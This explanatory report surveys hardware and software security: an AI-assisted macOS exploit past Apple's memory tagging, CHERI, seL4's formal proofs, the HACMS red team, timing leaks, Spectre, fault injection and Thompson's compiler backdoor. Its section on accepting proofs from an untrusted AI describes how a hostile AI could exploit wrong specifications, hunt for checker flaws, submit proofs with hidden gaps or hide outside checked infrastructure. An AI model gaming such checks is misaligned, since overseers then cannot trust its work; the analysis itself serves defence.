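Apple built a protection called Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) around MTE. It introduced MIE with its M5 and A19 chips (Daring Fireball, *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit Circumventing M5 Memory*, 2026).

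In May 2026 the security research team Calif announced that it had bypassed this protection on a Mac with an M5 chip. According to passages quoted in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*, the attack starts from an ordinary user account and gains full control of the machine, even with MIE protecting the kernel. Meignan--Masson and colleagues describe MTE's protection as probabilistic, and Calif likewise said that MIE "was never meant to be hacker-proof".

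Calif said that Mythos Preview found the flaws quickly because they belonged to known types, and that it helped throughout the work on the exploit. MIE was new, and Calif said that getting past it without human help could be difficult, so its own experts worked on that part. The work took five days, according to 9to5Mac's *Calif team details how Anthropic Mythos helped build a working macOS exploit* (2026).

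This is Calif's own account, and the team withheld its 55-page technical report until Apple had fixed the flaws. Calif didn't say in its announcement whether the exploit guessed a tag, learned one or avoided the check, so we can't use the exploit to assess the 1 in 16 odds. It does show that a small team with an AI model could defeat a new and well-funded defence in under a week. In Carlini and colleagues' terms, MIE created friction for these attackers but not a hard barrier.

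We can't conclude that CHERI would have stopped the same attack. It would have stopped any step that wrote outside an object's bounds. But if the exploit relied on freed kernel memory, neither CHERI-D nor its successor would have helped, because both protect only the heaps of ordinary programs.

### Memory-safe languages

Programmers can avoid most of these mistakes on the computers they already own by writing in a memory-safe language such as Rust or Java. The best-known evidence comes from Android, where memory-safety flaws fell from 76 per cent of vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, according to earlier work that the Munich team cites.

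A falling share can mean fewer memory-safety flaws or more flaws of other kinds. Suppose Android had 100 vulnerabilities in 2019, 76 of them in memory safety, and the number of others stayed at 24. For the share to drop to 24 per cent, memory-safety flaws would have to fall from 76 to about 8, a 90 per cent reduction. If the other flaws became more common, the real reduction was smaller. Google wrote more and more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages during those years, but it also added other defences, so the languages probably don't account for the whole reduction.

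The Munich team found no similar decline in seven open-source databases. About 7.8 per cent of 87,934 bug reports and published vulnerabilities from 2015 to 2025 concerned memory safety. This is a rough estimate, because an AI model sorted the reports and nobody checked its answers against a correctly labelled sample. The percentage also isn't comparable with Android's, because most of the reports were about ordinary bugs that nobody had classed as vulnerabilities.

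Porting these databases to CHERI took far less work than rewriting them would. SQLite has about 404,000 lines of code, and the Munich team got it running on CHERI by adding 35 lines and removing 3. LevelDB has 93,000 lines and needed about a dozen changes. The team warns that its versions may still contain bugs, and on CHERI it left the bounds on SQLite's allocator wider than they should be, to avoid further changes. Software checks also avoid a rewrite, but they slowed some LevelDB operations by up to 79 per cent.

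For new code, a safe language such as Rust has an advantage over CHERI because its compiler rejects many mistakes before the program runs. CHERI leaves the mistake in the product and turns an attack on it into a crash. Rust programs also crash in some cases, such as when they read past the end of an array, but the compiler rejects most uses of freed memory. Ordinary Rust code also can't read uninitialised memory, which basic CHERI allows.

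A safe language only protects the code written in it, though. Most large Rust programs also use C libraries or contain sections that turn off the compiler's checks. The flaw that Mythos Preview found in a virtual machine monitor was in such a section. On a conventional processor, an overflow in one of those libraries can overwrite data belonging to the safe code. If developers compile the whole program for CHERI, the processor stops the overflow at the edge of the buffer.

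Safe languages for new code and capability hardware for old code therefore work well together. But the old code that most needs the hardware may also be the hardest to move to it. MySQL, for example, has more than four million lines, so a rewrite is unlikely, and it is the one database that the Munich team couldn't get running on CHERI.

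## Proving an operating-system kernel correct

A CHERI processor can stop a kernel from writing past the end of a buffer, but not from giving one program's memory to another by mistake, because handing out memory is part of a kernel's job. To rule out mistakes like that, engineers can write down exactly what the kernel should do and prove that the code does it. In July 2009, a team at the Australian research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales finished such a proof for seL4, a kernel with 8,700 lines of C.

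A small program in *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, shows what a proof adds to testing. The program divides x by y if x is smaller than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, together run every line, and both pass. But the program divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, or when x = −1 and y = 0. A tester would probably think of these cases in a program this short, but can't be sure of finding every such case in a kernel. A proof has to cover all possible inputs, so an attempt to prove that this program never divides by zero would fail on these two cases.

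seL4 is a *microkernel*, which contains only what has to run with full privilege. Device drivers, file systems and network software run outside it as ordinary programs. The kernel manages memory, processor time, interrupts and messages between programs, and uses capabilities to control access to them. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its current size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines. He says that the work of verification grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take a hundred times as much work. Splitting it into ten independent modules could in theory reduce that to ten times, but the parts of a microkernel depend on each other too closely to split.

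### From security properties to machine code

The full proof connects five descriptions of the kernel, from the most abstract to the most concrete:

1. The security properties state what applications can't do to each other. An application can't change data without authorisation (integrity), learn it without authorisation (confidentiality) or interfere with another application's access to resources (availability).
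2. The abstract specification describes what each kernel operation does, but not how.
3. The executable specification adds the how, including the lists and tables that the kernel keeps.
4. The C code does the same work in a form that runs fast.
5. The machine code is the compiler's translation of the C code.

*Refinement* proofs connect the C code to the two specifications. They show that the more detailed version never does anything that the less detailed one doesn't allow. For example, the programs that are ready to run form a set in the abstract specification, but a linked list in C, where each entry points to its neighbours. Let σ be a state of the specification and s a state of the C program, and let R(σ, s) mean that the two match, so that the set and the list contain the same programs. For every kernel operation, the proof establishes that

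if R(σ, s) holds and the code can go from s to s′, then the specification allows a step from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds.

If the two states match once the kernel has started, they therefore still match after one operation, after two, and after any number.

This works only if the kernel's data is consistent before each operation. If one link in the list pointed to the wrong place, removing a program could corrupt the whole list. The team therefore had to prove *invariants*, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. Proving them took 80 per cent of the effort of connecting the two specifications, according to *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014). The finished proof rules out buffer overflows, crashes and endless loops in the verified code.

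Integrity carries over from the specification to the code. If the specification never lets one program overwrite another's data, code that follows it won't either. Confidentiality may not carry over, because code can leak a secret through a choice the specification leaves open. The original abstract specification let the scheduler, which decides what runs next, pick any program that was ready. Code that ran program 1 when a secret bit was 0 and program 2 when it was 1 would have met this specification, yet anyone who noticed which program ran would have learned the secret. Klein and colleagues therefore rewrote the specification to remove such choices, which took 18.5 person-months, almost as long as the confidentiality proofs. They could then prove that what a program observes doesn't depend on secrets it has no right to, although the proof doesn't cover timing.

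The 1972 panel worried that a compiler could insert a backdoor into flawless software. To address this, a separate set of tools compares the compiled machine code with the C code and proves that they behave the same way. The compiler can be large and unreliable, because a mistake that changed the kernel's behaviour would make the comparison fail.

The security properties also depend on how engineers set up the system. If they give two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other's memory, seL4 correctly allows the writes. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes a language called capDL, in which developers specify which programs hold which capabilities, and a start-up program that provably sets up the system to match.

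Not every processor has every proof. The seL4 Foundation lists most of the proofs in the table in *Verified Configurations* and adds integrity and confidentiality for 64-bit Arm in *seL4 News*. Heiser (2022), in *The seL4 Report*, lists the machine-code proof for RISC-V and dates it to May 2021. A dash means that none of these three sources lists a proof.

| | 32-bit Arm | 64-bit Arm | 64-bit RISC-V | 64-bit x86 (Intel, AMD) |
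|---|---|---|---|---|
| C code matches specification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrity | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Confidentiality | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Machine code matches C code | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Verified set-up | Yes | – | – | – |

Each "yes" applies to particular settings and usually to one circuit board. The 32-bit Arm version that can host other operating systems, for example, has only the proof in the first row. All the proofs assume the kernel runs on a single processor core, so a version that runs one seL4 kernel across all the cores of a laptop or server is unverified.

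### The size of the proof

Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years. Proving its C code correct took 20.5 person-years, including 9 for tools and methods that other projects could reuse. The security proofs took another 4.1 person-years and the machine-code proof about 2. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 lines of verified C, or about 27 lines of proof for every line of code. A proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL checks every step, so people don't have to. Heiser says the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

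Student projects and an early version for another processor had found 16 defects in the C code before its proof began in earnest. The proof found another 144 that testing had missed. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or changes that someone had forgotten to copy into the code. Many could still have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. For instance, one interrupt controller uses the value 255 to report "no interrupt", but in one place the code checked for zero.

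Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and its correctness proof at $362 per line. They compared this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for evaluation at EAL6, the second-highest Common Criteria level. In an earlier paper, they had given the rule of thumb as $10,000, which they now called "an embarrassing typo". Heiser had also used $10,000 per line in 2008, for the top level, which implied $200 million for a 20,000-line kernel. That total may therefore be ten times too high.

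Later changes to the kernel also need new proofs. The team designed and wrote one simple system call in a day, but updating the proof took up to a week. A larger change lets seL4 limit how much processor time each task uses, which matters in a car where the brakes and the radio share a chip. Heiser dates the first of this version's two refinement proofs to January 2022. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 proof effort, finished the second in 2026, but only for RISC-V.

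### What the proof takes for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what must be true for the proofs' conclusions to hold. The right-hand column gives an example of how each assumption could fail.

| Assumption | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| The handwritten assembly code is correct (about 340 lines on Arm) | The kernel restores the wrong data when it switches between programs |
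| The hardware works as the model describes | A fault or an attacker changes a bit in memory |
| The assembly code manages the processor's caches correctly | The processor uses an outdated record of who may access a page |
| The boot code is correct (about 1,200 lines) | The kernel starts with a wrong entry in its tables |
| The team listed every condition for the kernel's own use of virtual memory | The team forgot one, and the proof assistant can't notice |
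| Devices don't misuse their direct access to memory | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every channel for leaks (confidentiality only) | A program learns a secret by timing an operation |

Direct memory access makes drivers more dangerous than other programs. A network card, for example, writes incoming data directly into memory at an address its driver chooses. A faulty or malicious driver could choose an address inside the kernel, and the card would overwrite the kernel without running any kernel code. Many machines have an IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device can reach, but the proofs don't cover it. Someone therefore has to verify these drivers too, or rely on the IOMMU and the software that configures it.

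The seL4 Foundation reports no case since 2009 in which verified code departed from its specification. Over the same period, developers found defects in unverified versions, such as the multi-core one, and small defects in every kind of unverified code in the verified versions, including the boot code. This is the makers' own count, and it wouldn't include errors in the specification that the code correctly implemented. But it supports the proof, because the same project produced both the verified and unverified code and found defects only in the unverified code.

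seL4 17.0.0 fixed problems, including some that affected security, in unverified versions of the kernel and in code that verified versions include but the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems, but didn't say whether an AI model had found them.

Users of verified software may not know where the verified part ends. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) announced five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries that CE Labs promotes as verified. CE Labs replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. The two sides disagree about what counts as verified, but an application that uses a flawed library is at risk either way.

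### A correct proof of a wrong specification

A specification can be wrong even when the code follows it exactly. Imagine a kernel operation called `give`, which lets a program hand over a page of its memory to another program. Suppose its specification is as follows. If the caller owns page p and calls `give(p, B)`, then afterwards:

- B owns page p.
- Every other page has the same owner as before.
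- Every page has the same contents as before.

If the caller doesn't own page p, nothing changes. In C, the operation could look like this:

```
if (owner[p] != caller) return ERROR;
owner[p] = B;
return OK;
```

The proof is short. The first line of code stops anyone who doesn't own the page. The second changes one entry in the table of owners, and no line accesses the contents of a page.

Suppose a mail program has kept a password in page 7. When it no longer needs the page, the program gives it to a game that is short of memory, and the game can read the password. The condition about contents was presumably meant to stop the kernel from damaging data, but it guarantees this leak. If a programmer made the kernel clear the page before handing it over, the proof would fail.

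A proof about the specification can catch this kind of mistake. Anyone trying to prove that a program never obtains another's data without authorisation would be unable to complete the proof because of `give`. This is why seL4's security proofs are worth having in addition to the proof about its code. But someone still has to define "authorisation", because in other cases the mail program might be meant to let the recipient read the page. Heiser accepts that nobody can prove that a specification has every property people expect of it, because those expectations are informal.

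Larger systems have more room for such mistakes. A keynote in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) warns that each component may behave exactly as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable. If a web server running on seL4 lets people log in without a password, the kernel will still deliver an intruder's messages correctly. Klein and colleagues say that their proof doesn't make seL4 secure for every purpose.

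### The HACMS red team

The US military tried out seL4 on aircraft in DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. A *red team* of professional attackers tested both aircraft at the start of the programme and after each of its three 18-month phases.

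At the start, the attackers easily took control of both aircraft. They got into the quadcopter over Wi-Fi through the Linux system that ran its camera, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). From there they reached the encryption keys, replaced them and flew the drone from their own ground station. They got into the helicopter through a USB port.

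The engineers then used seL4 to separate the camera from the flight controls and the keys. They wrote new components in languages that rule out common mistakes, and generated the final system from a model of its design. According to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the attackers had the source code and documents and attended design meetings. They couldn't disrupt the flight of either rebuilt aircraft, even when they could run their own programs with full administrator rights in one partition.

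DARPA gave the red team six weeks to attack the rebuilt helicopter. When the team failed, DARPA gave it access to a non-critical partition, such as the camera's, and the team couldn't get out of it. In a later test, rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked the helicopter in flight. *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019) reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but not the aircraft's safe operation. The new design contained attacks but didn't prevent all of them. On the quadcopter, for example, attackers could still interrupt the camera.

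The red team tested assumptions of the seL4 proof. They attacked real aircraft, and a mistake in the boot code, a driver or the configuration could have let them out of the partition. Proofs and break-in tests also tend to miss different mistakes, so passing both is better evidence than passing only one.

But six weeks of failed attacks don't prove that no attack exists, and this team worked without today's AI systems. The engineers also changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much the kernel's proof contributed. An unverified microkernel that isolated the camera might also have stopped the attackers. DARPA wrote that the attackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition, but that guarantee depended on unproved assumptions about the hardware and configuration.

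### Whether a capable enough defender wins

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known as davidad, drew a stronger conclusion from the exercise. In *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) said HACMS had shown that people can build systems without any exploitable software bugs. He argued that if attackers and defenders both become as capable as possible, "the defender just wins" in software. He expects AI to make the necessary proofs much less work to produce.

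HACMS can't support a claim that broad, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If an attacker can reach a program only through its inputs, and no sequence of inputs makes the program reveal a key, then a cleverer attacker can't get the key that way either. By contrast, an attacker who can make more guesses has a better chance of defeating memory tagging, and a strong enough force can always break a physical wall.

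The argument describes where the contest would end and is little help in judging who is ahead in the meantime. It also applies only to software. Dalrymple excludes supply-chain tampering and physical or electromagnetic attacks, and he is less sure that anyone can secure hardware against them. Even within software, specifications can be wrong. The attacker who receives page 7 gets the password even though the code is correct and the proof is valid. To win, the defender has to be good at writing specifications as well as proofs.

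Drivers are another gap. Dalrymple says, for example, that adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them would take a lot of work. But some drivers can be small. In LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, the driver for one network controller has only 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. LionsOS can also run an unmodified Linux driver in its own virtual machine and use an IOMMU to stop the device from accessing other memory.

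But isolation doesn't protect the data a driver handles. If a company runs an AI model on Nvidia chips, the driver typically controls the memory that holds the model. An attacker who takes over the driver may then be able to steal the model without compromising the kernel. Either the driver itself has to be trustworthy, or the designers have to prevent it from accessing the model.

### Accepting proofs from an untrusted AI

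In 2023, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, proposed a way to use a powerful AI's work without trusting the AI. The AI would have to supply a proof with each program or design, and people would use the work only if a small program had checked the proof and found it valid.

The idea relies on a proof being much easier to check than to find. If a stranger claims that 8,051 is not a prime number, we could spend a while looking for its factors. If he adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, we can confirm his claim with one multiplication, whether or not he is honest. Similarly, a proof assistant can check a proof without knowing who wrote it or why. seL4's developers already check their compiler's output in this way instead of trusting the compiler.

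Omohundro would use this approach to get software without security holes, hardware that provably leaks no signals to hostile sensors, and social mechanisms that resist manipulation. For software, the specifications of the programming language and the processor give a fairly exact model to reason about. Hardware is harder, because a proof that a chip leaks nothing covers only the kinds of leak included in the model. Nobody has a precise definition that separates manipulation from ordinary persuasion, so it isn't clear what the AI should prove. Omohundro also acknowledges that an AI could hide outside the protected infrastructure, where the checks wouldn't apply.

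An untrusted prover also makes wrong specifications more dangerous. A human programmer who misses the problem with `give` will probably still clear some pages out of habit. A hostile AI could look for cases where the specification allows harm, exploit them, and still supply a valid proof. If the AI also writes the specification, the proof shows only that the program does what the AI specified.

The checker could have bugs as well. The seL4 Foundation considers this unlikely for Isabelle, which keeps the part that people have to trust small and lets a separate program check its proofs. That is reassuring when the people writing proofs are honest, because a mistake would get through only if it happened to hit a flaw in the checker. A hostile AI would search for such a flaw. People could run several checkers written by different teams, so that the AI would need a single proof that exploits flaws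 in all of them. They would also have to reject proofs with hidden gaps. Isabelle, for instance, lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and continue, and the seL4 team finished its proof in 2009 when it removed the last "sorry".

Despite these objections, the proposal is still convincing for software with a clear purpose. For example, decompressing a compressed file should return the original, and people can state that requirement in one line and read it carefully. The proposal is much less convincing for a program whose purpose takes thousands of lines to describe, because few people will notice a bad line.

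### AI-written proofs so far

AI systems have become much better at writing proofs about programs. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) reports a benchmark in which ordinary language models had to write programs and proofs from formal specifications. The models succeeded in 82 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave more of the reasoning to automatic solvers, which probably helps. On the narrower task of verification in Dafny, success rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

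These tasks are exercises with specifications already written, so the scores don't show how much human help a model would need to prove an existing kernel correct. The invariants that took most of the work on seL4 connect distant parts of the program, so a model that can prove short programs correct one at a time might still struggle with them.

Some engineers combine language models with an automatic checker instead. *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a checker that follows a program's loops for a fixed number of rounds and searches for any input that breaks a rule. If it finds one, a language model can propose a repair, and the tool checks the program again. A loop that writes one byte per round into a 16-byte buffer first overflows in round 17, so a check of ten rounds would miss the flaw. To cover any number of rounds, the tool needs an invariant for the loop. Language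 models can suggest invariants too, and the tool must prove each one before using it, so a wrong suggestion does no harm.

The survey reports that Nvidia has used this approach. It also discloses that Cordeiro leads the tool's development and co-founded a company based on it, and it points readers to independent competition results. Even when the tool succeeds, it usually proves a narrower property than the seL4 team did, such as that a program never overflows a buffer.

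The seL4 figures give a rough idea of how much human work AI could save. Excluding the reusable tools, the correctness proof took about 11.5 person-years, of which writing the abstract specification took four months, or about 3 per cent. If AI did everything else, people would have far less work to do, but still more than four months' worth, because the first refinement proof led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification. About half of the changes made at that stage concerned mistakes in the design or its algorithms, and people would still have to decide whether each correction matches what they want.

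## Timing leaks, physical faults and compromised chips

The seL4 proofs assume that the processor works as their model describes. But a processor can carry out every instruction correctly and still reveal a secret through how long it takes. An attacker can also disturb a chip so that it makes mistakes, or alter it before it reaches the buyer.

### Reading a secret from the clock

*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives a tiny program that leaks a secret number. The program reads the memory cell whose address is the secret, then reads a cell that the attacker chooses. The attacker can't see the secret but can measure how long the program takes.

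The processor copies memory into its cache in blocks, which hold 32 cells in this case. Suppose the secret is 1,000 and the cache is empty at the start of each run.

1. The program reads cell 1,000, and the processor copies cells 992 to 1,023 into the cache.
2. The attacker chooses cell 0. The processor has to fetch it from main memory, which can take hundreds of cycles.
3. He runs the program again with cells 32, 64, 96 and so on. Each run is slow.
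4. When he reaches cell 992, the second read takes only a few cycles, because that block is already in the cache.

He now knows that the secret lies between 992 and 1,023. If it could have been any number from 0 to 65,535, he has learned 11 of its 16 bits. The other 5 bits only select a cell within the block, so they don't affect the timing.

Both reads are legitimate. A bounds register would allow them, and so would a CHERI processor if the program had valid capabilities for both cells. seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing leaks between programs either. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that this is because the verification doesn't model time.

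Programmers can avoid the leak by never using a secret as a memory address or to decide which instructions to run. This can slow a program down. To look up one entry in a table of 2,048 blocks without revealing which one, it may have to read all 2,048. These precautions also aren't enough on every processor. Reineke points out that some processors multiply by zero faster than by other numbers, so the time taken to multiply by a secret reveals whether it is zero. On other processors, the same program is safe. Programmers can't tell from the instruction set whether a processor has this problem, and manufacturers don't publish enough detail for them to work it out.

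### Spectre

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, can leak data that a program shouldn't be able to access. It exploits the predictions that fast processors make when running programs. If a program has to check a condition and the necessary data hasn't arrived from memory, the processor predicts the outcome and continues. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results.

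Consider this code, where `size` is the number of entries in list A:

```
if (input < size) {
    y = A[input];
    z = B[y];
}
```

Suppose A has 16 entries, each entry of B has its own cache block, and the secret value 83 is stored in memory where entry 200 of A would be.

1. The attacker sends many valid requests, so the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
2. He sends 200. While the processor waits for `size`, it goes ahead and reads the secret, 83.
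3. It then reads entry 83 of B, which copies that entry into the cache.
4. The value of `size` arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards both results. The entry of B stays in the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each entry of B. Only entry 83 is fast.

The range check is correct, and a proof that this code never reads past the end of A would also be correct, but it would cover only the instructions whose results the processor keeps.

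### Time protection

Operating systems already stop programs from reading each other's memory. In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) argued that they should also stop programs from affecting each other's timing, and tried this in the seL4 kernel. The kernel gives each program its own share of the larger caches. When it switches between programs, it resets smaller components, such as the fastest caches and the branch predictors, to a fixed state so that the next program's speed can't depend on what the previous one did.

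The kernel can reset only the state that the processor provides a way to reset. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) notes that the seL4 prototype couldn't close every timing channel because processors then lacked the necessary mechanisms.

Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, added the missing mechanism to OpenC910, a fast commercial RISC-V design that its maker has published. At each switch, their system does the following:

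1. It saves the program's registers to memory.
2. It writes any changed data in the fastest cache back to memory, then empties the caches and branch predictors inside the core.
3. It clears almost all the other hidden state in the core.
4. It restores the registers and waits until 15,000 cycles have passed.

The wait is necessary because a cache full of changed data takes longer to empty, and that delay would reveal something about the previous program. The registers must be saved because a fast processor moves their contents around internally and keeps a table of where they are. Clearing that table without a saved copy would lose the program's data.

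OpenC910 already had commands for emptying its caches and predictors. The researchers added one instruction to clear the remaining internal state, with no notable effect on the chip's area or speed. They then ran a program that tried to signal numbers to a second program through the data cache, the instruction cache or the branch predictor. All three channels worked without the protection, but with it the researchers measured no more information getting through than random noise would produce.

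Programs ran 1.0 per cent slower on average and at most 1.6 per cent slower. The kernel switched every 10 million cycles, and 15,000 cycles are only 0.15 per cent of that, so most of the slowdown probably comes from refilling the emptied caches. A system that switched ten times as often would presumably slow down about ten times as much. On a simpler core, an earlier version of the instruction added fewer than 320 cycles per switch, according to *A Heterogeneous RISC-V based SoC for Secure Nano-UAV Navigation* (2024).

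That overhead is low, but the protection only works between programs that take turns on one core. Two programs running at once on different cores can still slow each other down by competing for shared hardware, such as the connection to main memory. Emptying the cache at a switch also doesn't help when attacker and victim run inside the same program, or when a server takes longer to answer if a secret bit is 1.

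Time protection also lacks a guarantee like those for seL4's other security properties. In 2023, *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* described a way to extend the existing proofs by treating hidden processor state much like memory that another program might read. At that point, nobody had proved any such system free of timing channels. Wistoff and his colleagues also used an experimental version of seL4.

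### Contracts about leakage

Any such proof needs a reliable statement of what the processor can leak, called a *leakage contract*. In one of Reineke's examples, every memory access leaks its address and every multiplication leaks its second number.

The contract divides the work between programmers and chip designers. Let T(s) be the list of everything a program leaks under the contract when its secret is s, and let O(s) be what an attacker can observe on the real processor.

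- The programmer shows that T(s) = T(s′) for any two secrets s and s′.
- The chip designer shows that, for any program, O(s) = O(s′) whenever T(s) = T(s′).

It follows that O(s) = O(s′), so the attacker's observations don't depend on the secret.

The cache program fails the programmer's test because it uses the secret as an address. The Spectre code passes because, under the contract, the program runs one instruction at a time and never reaches the two reads when the input is 200. If a processor leaks the secret anyway, it has broken the contract, and the chip designer has to fix the processor.

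A contract may allow more leakage than the processor has. In another of Reineke's examples, division takes one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1, and 32 cycles otherwise. A contract that treats the whole divisor as public is simpler and still safe, although programmers then have to avoid some harmless divisions.

The chip designer's half is much harder to check. Most commercial designs are secret, so outsiders can't analyse them. Open designs are easier to study, and *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) tests them against two leakage contracts before manufacture. Such tests can find violations of a contract, but they can't show that a processor obeys it for every program.

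### Causing faults on purpose

Hardware faults are fairly common, although the 1972 panel thought they rarely mattered for security. Mozilla received about 470,000 crash reports in one week, and roughly 25,000 of them looked like possible cases of a flipped bit in memory, according to an engineer cited in *CHERI under Fault Injection*.

An attacker can also cause such errors deliberately, which is called *fault injection*. A brief dip in the supply voltage or an irregular clock pulse can make a processor skip part of an instruction. A laser can flip chosen bits, but the attacker has to open the chip's package first. Some methods work remotely. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in the neighbouring rows flip.

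CHERI's threat model excludes physical attacks. *CHERI under Fault Injection*, a master's thesis that Eva Schreyer submitted at KTH in Sweden in July 2026, examines what happens if an attacker uses them. Schreyer modified an emulator of a CHERI-RISC-V machine so that it could flip a capability's validity tag or one bit of its compressed bounds, or write to memory without the usual checks. She then attacked small programs containing bugs that CHERI normally makes harmless.

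| Attack | Faults needed | What the faults changed |
|---|---|---|
| Use a forged pointer | 1 | Validity tag |
| Overflow a buffer and change a login flag | 1 | Bounds |
| Replace a return address with ordinary data | 2 | Bounds and tag |
| Replace a return address with a genuine capability | 1 | Bounds |
| Replace a return address by skipping checks | 1, 11 or 81 | The check on each write |
| Keep using freed memory after its reuse | 1 | The map of freed memory |

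A single bit can do this much damage because nothing protects the compressed bounds. In one test, a capability for 511 bytes grew by 64 bytes when one bit flipped and by 2,048 when a different bit flipped. The processor then enforced the new bounds as if they were genuine. In the login attack, the program stored its flag directly after a 16-byte buffer, so writing a seventeenth byte overwrote the flag and the program granted access.

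The number of skipped checks depends on the distance to the target. The return address began 96 bytes from the start of a 16-byte buffer, which left 80 bytes to cross. Writing one byte at a time took 81 faults, including one for the return address. Writing eight bytes at a time took 11. When the return address came directly after the buffer, one fault was enough.

These are minimum numbers of faults. The thesis gives no success rates, because Schreyer used an emulator that put every fault exactly where she wanted it, and didn't test a physical chip. Suppose a laser hits the right bit at the right moment once in 1,000 tries. A one-fault attack then takes 1,000 tries on average, but a two-fault attack takes a million if both faults must succeed in the same run.

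She also made the generous assumption that the attacker had the program's source code and knew its layout in memory. The one-fault attack that used a genuine capability also required the program to contain a suitable one and a routine that would copy it to the right place. A more elaborate attack on a 64-bit machine failed, partly because it had to overwrite more than 1,056 bytes with an input of at most 1,023.

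CHERI still makes an attacker's work harder, because on an ordinary processor he can exploit the same bugs without causing any faults. The danger is greatest for devices he can take away and experiment on, such as door locks and car electronics.

Schreyer proposed several countermeasures but didn't test them. Error-correcting memory could repair a single flipped bit in the tags or in the map of freed memory. A cryptographic code attached to each capability could reveal altered bounds. Neither helps if the processor skips the check. To guard against that, a program could test the address separately before an important write, so the attacker would need a second fault. Some safety-critical processors, such as those in aircraft, run the same operation on several circuits and compare the results, but this costs much more.

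### Thompson's compiler

All these defences assume that the system is the one its designers intended. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how hard this is to check in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A computer runs a compiler's translation of the source code, and the compiler is itself a program that somebody translated with an earlier compiler. Thompson's attack works like this:

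1. He changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a backdoor that accepts a password he knows.
2. He adds a second rule. Whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both rules into the result.
3. He compiles this source code and installs the result as the official compiler.
4. He removes both rules from the source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean. But the infected compiler still adds the backdoor when it compiles the login program, and it produces another infected compiler when it compiles the clean compiler source. The rules persist as long as people build each compiler with the previous one.

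*Reproducible builds* reveal a simpler kind of tampering. Normally, two people who compile the same source code get slightly different files, because compilers record details such as the date. If developers remove those differences, everyone should get identical files. In 2020, intruders at the software company SolarWinds added malicious code while the company's machines were building its product. An independent build from the clean source code would have produced a different file. The method doesn't detect Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same infected compiler, because all their files will match.

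David A. Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005) closes that gap with the help of a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. The result should behave like the suspect compiler, although its machine code will look different.
2. Use that result to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the new file with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

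If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, both files come from the same source code, translated by programs that behave the same way, so they should be identical. If it contains Thompson's rules, the new file lacks them and the two files differ. The unrelated compiler may have faults, even a different backdoor, as long as it compiles this particular source code correctly. The method can't detect a backdoor written openly in the source code, so somebody has to find that kind by reading the code.

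seL4's comparison of machine code with C code also exposes a compiler that tampers with the kernel, on the processors that have that proof. But the comparison runs on a chip, and the chip has a long history of translation too.

### Hidden circuits and counterfeit parts

Engineers describe a new chip in code that resembles a programming language. Design software turns the description into logic gates and then into a physical layout, which a factory uses to make the chip. *The Die is Cast* (Levine, 2020) describes how an attacker could interfere at each stage.

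During design, a tampered tool can add a circuit that appears nowhere in the engineers' description, much as Thompson's compiler added a backdoor. Designers also license ready-made blocks from other companies, and a leading supplier's blocks may end up in tens of billions of chips. The buyer has no known-good copy to compare a block with. At the factory, someone could alter the layout, or the chemical treatment that determines how transistors behave. Later, a distributor could substitute a counterfeit, or an assembler could add an extra chip to a circuit board.

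Counterfeits are easy to buy. In 2011, the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company and asked online suppliers for military-grade chips with part numbers that didn't exist. It received 40 offers from vendors in China, and several delivered. The evidence for deliberate sabotage is weaker. In 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that spies had hidden chips on data-centre circuit boards, but nobody has publicly verified the story, though Levine considers the method realistic.

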